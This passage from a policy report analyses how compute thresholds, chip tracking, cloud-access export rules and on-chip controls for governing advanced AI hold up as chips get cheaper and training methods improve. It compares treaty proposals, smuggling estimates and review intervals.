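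Cheaper chips would gradually bring the limit within reach of ordinary buyers. If prices fell 23 per cent a year, the middle rate for hardware, $416,000 worth of chips would cost $5,000 after about 17 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would take just over 12.

Some buyers could reach the limit sooner. The draft also measures H100-equivalents by total processing performance, the scale used in American export controls. By that measure, one Rubin counts as almost nine H100s, so two would exceed the limit. A buyer could also exceed it with 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards, which together cost $76,000 at launch prices. If gaming cards improve by 28 to 36 per cent a year, a single card will exceed the limit between late 2036 and late 2039, and governments would then have to raise the limit or inspect people's homes.

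Software progress pushes the limit in the opposite direction. Scher and colleagues note that if the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. It would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, or in a little over one year if the compute needed fell tenfold annually. The draft would therefore also ban research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much a research ban would slow the fall in the compute needed.

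A cluster of 16 H100s draws roughly 22 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is too little for inspectors to spot from outside. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Enforcement at 16, which they call "likely to be challenging", would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and rewards for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think whistleblowers and checks on who has held each chip could work even for fairly small clusters.

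These methods are most promising when a government wants to find clusters owned by private companies, because it can demand records, question suppliers and search buildings. They are much weaker if the government itself is hiding the cluster, because it controls the records and can punish informants. Scher and colleagues propose letting other countries demand inspections at short notice, but inspectors would still need some reason to suspect a particular building.

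### Limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they reviewed. The four were the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The table converts limits in FLOP/s into H100s at 16-bit precision.

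| Proposal | Training ban | Training needs approval or a licence | Clusters need monitoring or a licence | Cluster ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

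The proposals have very different aims. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would still allow licensed developers to do training runs as large as the largest known one, about 5×10^26 FLOP, while a ban at 10^24 would forbid new models the size of DeepSeek's R1. But all three limits for monitoring or licensing clusters are at least ten times below the size that observers can reliably recognise from outside, so enforcing any of them would require tracking chips as well as searching for buildings.

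A cluster limit should also be low enough that clusters below it can't easily be used to evade the training threshold. Under *Keep the Future Human*, an owner could run just under 1,000 H100s without a licence. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months, so someone could secretly carry out a run that legally needs a licence. With the limit of 100 H100s in *A Narrow Path*, the same run would take almost eight years. This margin is much larger, but software progress could still eliminate it.

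### Chips without a known owner

If searching for buildings cannot find small clusters, governments can count the chips that factories have made and subtract those they can locate. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million AI chips by late 2025, and it attributes 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners.

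Most of those 3.36 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware in this category. One of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, and use this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

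That bound is weak because the total is uncertain. Epoch AI says that most of its 90 per cent intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold above and below the central estimate. Even a 5 per cent error in the total would be a million chips. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch has located only about 15 per cent of the chips. Manufacturers' records would give a much better count than public estimates, but governments would have to obtain them.

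Smuggling shows that chips are hard to track even when a government is trying. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The study estimates the total in two ways. The researchers first added up indictments and press reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two large cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. They then adjusted for false reports, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, which raised the figure to about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers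 on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, then added an allowance for deals that bypass those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If all 282,000 had reached China and made up 80 per cent of the total, the total would be about 350,000, but at 10 per cent it would be 2.8 million. The researchers used a central value of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, crimes that may not resemble chip smuggling.

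Other estimates are of a similar size. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

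The Chinese government could probably find many smuggled chips if it joined an agreement and wanted to comply, because selling them is legal in China. American officials would still have to judge whether China's declaration of its chips was complete, and their own estimate of the missing chips could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Even a nearly complete declaration would leave a lot of hardware outside an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that many of the verification systems it requires do not exist yet. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, the undeclared 1 per cent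 would have been about 220,000, enough for 22 sites of 10,000 each.

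## Choosing rules that stay useful as computing gets cheaper

A government can use rules on computing power to supervise whichever companies lead in AI, or to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. It has to choose between these aims before it can set a threshold. A threshold meant to cover only the leaders has to rise about fivefold a year, in step with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model with the dangerous ability has to fall by a factor of three to ten each year as software improves.

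### The case for supervising the leaders

Aarne and Petrie think it will probably be enough to govern "the ever-moving frontier". They expect the developers with the most compute to stay ahead as costs fall, and those developers can use their better models to protect everyone else. A model that was dangerous when it was new becomes less dangerous once defenders have a stronger one.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the best models stop improving, a large company can run many more copies than an attacker can. Governments that take this approach require a few companies to test new models and report dangerous abilities, then use the time before others catch up to prepare.

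In the earlier worked example, the ability first appears in a training run that costs $192 million. The cost has to fall 19-fold before a developer with $10 million can train such a model. If hardware improves 30 per cent a year, the preparation time is 14 months if software improves tenfold a year and 26 months if it improves threefold. But open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four months on average, so their release cuts that time by more than two-thirds. A government that relies on the leaders' head start should therefore worry more about decisions to release open-weight models than about the price of chips.

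Aarne and Petrie expect people with a few chips to pose little threat, because secure hardware would stop them from obtaining powerful models. That protection does not help if a company publishes its model.

A head start also helps little where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, for example by restricting laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Heim and Pilz add that some dangerous biological models, such as those that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, may need little compute. A small group could train one before any leading company did.

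Even where defence is possible, it may take longer than the critical period. A defensive system might need legal permission to act on sensitive networks, or to read private messages to detect manipulation. Pilz and colleagues also warn that leading models are little use for defence if their developers can't control them.

### The case for a fixed limit

Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The paper calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after modification. Such a model is dangerous no matter who is ahead, and falling costs eventually put it within reach of many developers.

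Barnett would prohibit training runs above a set size, because containing a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training. A few GPUs are enough to run such a model, and governments have no reliable way to confirm that a developer has deleted it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

The paper lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

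| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need less compute; the creation of a dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; chip production in too many places; training across scattered sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
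| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Cheaper hardware mainly contributes to the spread of untracked chips, which is difficult but not impossible to reverse. Software progress is even harder to reverse, because no one can take back a better method once researchers know it.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as recording who owns AI chips, but a weaker one for any particular limit, because the same warning would apply in any year. Barnett also expects restraint lasting more than a few months to require some restrictions on AI research, which would be much more burdensome than keeping records.

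The plan works best if no catastrophically dangerous model exists yet. Once one does, governments have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including very small ones. As Heim and Koessler noted, the danger from a given ability can fall as defences improve.

### Which aim suits which danger

The better aim depends on the kind of harm. A head start is valuable against hacking because defenders can use the leading models to find and fix flaws first. Supervising the leading developers makes sense here, provided they don't release their models too soon.

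A fixed limit makes more sense for a model that could automate AI research. The first such model will probably need a very large training run, which governments can detect. Barnett warns that once the model exists, people could improve AI quickly just by running it, and that there is no equivalent of a security patch.

Neither aim works well for specialised biological models. A compute limit low enough to cover them would also cover a lot of harmless research, so controls on laboratories and DNA orders are more promising.

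### Moving a threshold up or down

The next table starts with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and changes it in two ways. One version rises fivefold a year, in line with the largest training runs, and the other falls to a tenth of its level each year, in line with the compute needed for a fixed ability. The costs assume that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year.

| Years from now | Threshold that follows the leaders | Cost of a run that size | Threshold that follows a fixed ability | Cost of a run that size |
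|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $192 million | 10^26 | $192 million |
| 1 | 5×10^26 | $740 million | 10^25 | $15 million |
| 2 | 2.5×10^27 | $2.8 billion | 10^24 | $1.1 million |
| 3 | 1.25×10^28 | $11 billion | 10^23 | $88,000 |

After two years, the thresholds differ by a factor of 2,500, or 225 if software progress is only threefold a year. The rising threshold covers a few companies that can spend billions of dollars on one model, while the falling one soon covers small businesses and university departments. After three years, the falling threshold reaches 10^23 FLOP, which at least 201 models had already reached by the count cited earlier.

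Leaving the threshold at 10^26 would serve neither aim, so a government with both aims needs two thresholds, one that rises over time and one that falls. It could put heavy duties on developers above the rising threshold and require only a short test for one specific danger above the falling threshold.

The EU has not decided whether to raise or lower its threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Raising it would suit a rule meant to supervise the leading developers, but not one meant to limit a fixed level of ability.

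### Setting the threshold relative to the largest run

The regulator's workload grows if a threshold stays fixed. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with each year adding more models than the year before.

A threshold could also cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. One study's median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staff around it.

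A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, can jump suddenly. The largest known run took about 5×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5×10^25. If one company trained a model with 5×10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5×10^26 and exempt almost everyone else. The regulator could avoid this by basing the threshold on the third-largest run or by capping its yearly increase. It would also need honest figures from the leading companies, which may prefer to keep them secret.

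American export policy already includes a relative limit. Under the case-by-case review of chip sales to China that began in January 2026, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). Other conditions include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

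If American customers buy a million of these chips, Chinese customers can buy up to 500,000. If lower prices triple American purchases, the cap rises to 1.5 million. The United States keeps its two-to-one lead in that product, but China can buy three times as many chips as before. The cap is a reasonable way to preserve a lead, but it works poorly if the goal is to keep China below a fixed amount of computing power.

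### What the other options cost

A threshold is only one way to decide who or what a rule covers. The table lists the main options and an early sign that each is failing.

| Option | Main cost | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Developers cannot be sure which rules will apply next year | The review date passes without a decision |
| Relative threshold | Developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered | A model below the threshold matches the dangerous abilities of one above it |
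| Capability tests | Skilled staff, computing time and access to unreleased models | Users find a dangerous ability that the tests missed |
| Company spending or revenue limits | Duties may also fall on a large company's harmless models | A company below the limit produces a model close to the frontier |
| Cloud access instead of chip sales | Users lose privacy and depend on a provider | Customers split large jobs among several providers |
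| Tracking from the factory | Records and inspections throughout each chip's life | Inspectors cannot find registered chips |
| Controls built into chips | Years of design work and new security risks | Inspectors find chips with altered controls |

### How often to review a number

Suppose a regulator can tolerate a threshold that is wrong by a factor *k*, and the correct value changes by a factor *r* each year. It should review the threshold after at most

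*t* = ln *k* / ln *r*

years. With a tolerance of threefold, that means every six months if the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, and once a year if it falls threefold. A threshold that follows the largest training runs needs a review every eight months. A limit that depends only on hardware prices can wait about four years.

California's yearly review is therefore just frequent enough to keep up with the slow rate of software progress, but the legislature still has to act on the advice. Ansari notes that the EU's law has no formula for updating its threshold automatically. A legislature could avoid delays by writing a formula that raises or lowers the threshold each January, but it would still have to choose which trend the formula follows, and so which of the two aims the law serves.

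### Testing models before release

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute does, and cheaper chips do not make them outdated. Three bills before the US Congress rely on them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

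The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow.

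Approval before release suits a government that relies on a head start, because it can delay the spread of a dangerous ability while defenders prepare. It is less useful for preventing a fixed danger from existing, because someone could steal or secretly copy a finished model before it reaches the regulator. Evaluators inside a company could warn of danger earlier, during training, and limits on the growth of abilities come closer to Barnett's aim.

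Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 5-fold at the slow rate of software progress and 32-fold at the faster one. Legislators would have to allow for this delay if they used a compute threshold to decide which models to test.

Tests also have gaps. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how AI could cause catastrophic harm. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence that a system is safe than bad results are that it is dangerous.

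### Covering companies instead of models

A rule can apply to a company based on its spending or revenue and cover all its models. This prevents some ways of avoiding a training-compute threshold. For example, if a covered company distils its best model into a small one, the small model is still covered, however little compute its training took. The company's accounts may also be easier to check than a count of training operations.

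The weakness of a dollar limit is that companies can do more each year without exceeding it. If hardware improves 30 per cent a year and software threefold, a company that spends $100 million on training next year can do as much as one that spends $390 million today. With tenfold software progress, the figure is $1.3 billion. To keep a fixed ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall as fast as hardware and software together improve.

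Spending is a better measure for supervising the leading developers, because their budgets have grown over time. Revenue is less reliable, because a start-up could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything. Such a company would have only the lighter duties under California's law, which has a revenue threshold.

### Renting chips instead of selling them

Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them access through the cloud instead. The chips then stay in large data centres that governments can find, and small companies can still use them. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer's access, which a manufacturer cannot do once it has sold a chip.

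Cloud companies already record much of what a regulator would need, such as the number and type of chips each customer uses and how long they run. Ansari reports that software can use such data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even so, many warnings may be false. Suppose a general cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It will flag 95 of the training jobs but also 495 others, so about five out of six warnings will be wrong.

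Researchers have not systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their jobs, and it works less well when a customer splits a job across several providers. Identity checks have a similar weakness, because a customer that one provider refuses can try another.

For years, American export controls did not cover renting chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

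A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there.

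"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. Earlier export rules used the same measure for individual chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as one system. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

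Controlling access has the advantage of reaching chips already in use. Data centres that were providing this much computing power to the affected companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The government had been more lenient earlier in the year. In guidance dated May, BIS (2026) let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the rules keep using chips they had already installed.

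The new rule may be expensive for cloud companies. About two weeks after it took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of business that customers delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is one firm's count, and some delayed deals may still go ahead. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running their finished models abroad. American officials would find it harder to monitor chips in China than chips in Malaysia.

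### Tracking chips from the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose tracking chips from production onwards through a register of AI chips, chip factories and data centres, with random inspections. Governments would first use manufacturers' records to take a census of existing chips, and might recall some to add security hardware.

The cost of inspections depends on how small a loss matters. If *n* chips have something wrong with them and inspectors check a random fraction *p* of all chips, the chance of finding at least one of the *n* is

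1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie use this formula for chips that someone has tampered with. Checking one chip in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. The formula works equally well for registered chips that have gone missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls below 10 per cent, and inspectors have to check ten times as many chips to restore it to 63 per cent.

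Tracking chips becomes more expensive as software improves, because a dangerous training run needs fewer of them. If the number needed falls tenfold in a year, inspections have to become ten times as frequent to give the same protection. Governments that only want to supervise the leading developers avoid this problem, because a few hundred missing chips are not enough to train a frontier model.

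### Controls built into chips

A chip could enforce some rules itself. It might work only if its location has been verified, or count its operations and stop at a licensed amount. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 small security circuits on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a per cent of the transistors on an H100.

Rival governments might not trust a single design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor and that the chip would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to resist every attack, provided tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

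The main drawback is the time required. Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Manufacturers could adapt the H100's existing performance counters sooner, but the chip's owner can access those through its built-in software, so they offer little protection against an owner determined to cheat.

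If software progress cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, the total cut over the shorter of those periods, five and a half years, would be about 420-fold. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which 19 H100s could perform in a year. Most chips made before the controls were introduced would still lack them, and a few dozen of those chips would be enough to train the model.

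How quickly chips with the controls replace older ones depends on sales. If every new chip has the controls from a certain date, and the computing power of the chips sold keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the share of computing power without the controls falls quickly, even if nobody retires an old chip.

| Years after controls become standard | Share without controls if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Share without controls if sales grow 1.5-fold a year |
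|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 9% |

The amount of old hardware falls much more slowly than its share of the total. H100s went on sale in 2022 and were still in heavy demand four years later. If a chip stays in use for six years, some chips without controls will still be running six years after the controls become standard, which is seven and a half to ten years from now once development time is included. At the recent rate of growth, each year of delay also multiplies the stock of chips without controls by about 2.5.

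The falling share helps a government that wants to supervise the leading developers, since they will need the newest chips to stay ahead. The absolute amount of computing power matters more if the aim is to keep a fixed danger out of reach. Even 0.4 per cent of the world's computing power could be enough to train a dangerous model if the amount required had fallen far enough.

### Matching a rule to its aim

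The American rule on remote access shows how to match a rule to its aim and to the relevant trends.

1. State the aim. The rule is meant to stop companies from evading earlier export controls. Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of those controls as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier models. The main aim is therefore to preserve a lead, although a government might also want the rule to keep a fixed danger out of reach.

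2. Work out what the limit allows. A TPP of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 86 Rubins. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 760 H100s perform 9.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, about 2 per cent of the largest known training run. They could complete a run the size of DeepSeek's R1 in five months, for about $8 million at late-November rents.

3. Apply the trend that matters for the aim. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a year's work at the limit will equal less than 0.1 per cent of the largest run after two years. Cheaper hardware will bring more customers up to the limit, but it will not raise the amount of arithmetic they can do. To keep a fixed ability out of reach, the limit would have to fall with the compute that the ability needs. At tenfold a year, it would drop to 76 H100s after one year and to a single server of eight after two. At threefold a year, it would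 reach a single server in about four years.

4. Look for ways around the rule. A customer might rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected providers, use smuggled chips or download an open-weight model. TPP also ignores memory, so newer chips may let a customer run more copies of a model without exceeding the limit.

5. Choose the rule, a review date and a sign of failure. To preserve a lead, the government can keep the present limit for several years and check it every eight months or so against the largest training runs. It should reconsider if a Chinese developer uses no more than the permitted amount and still produces a model close to the frontier. To keep a fixed danger out of reach, the government would need to lower the limit at least once a year, add tests before release and decide in advance what to do once the limit reaches a single server.

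The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the size of the limit and on how the government adds up linked data centres. The second point is especially important because it will determine how easily a customer can split a large job into pieces that need no licence.
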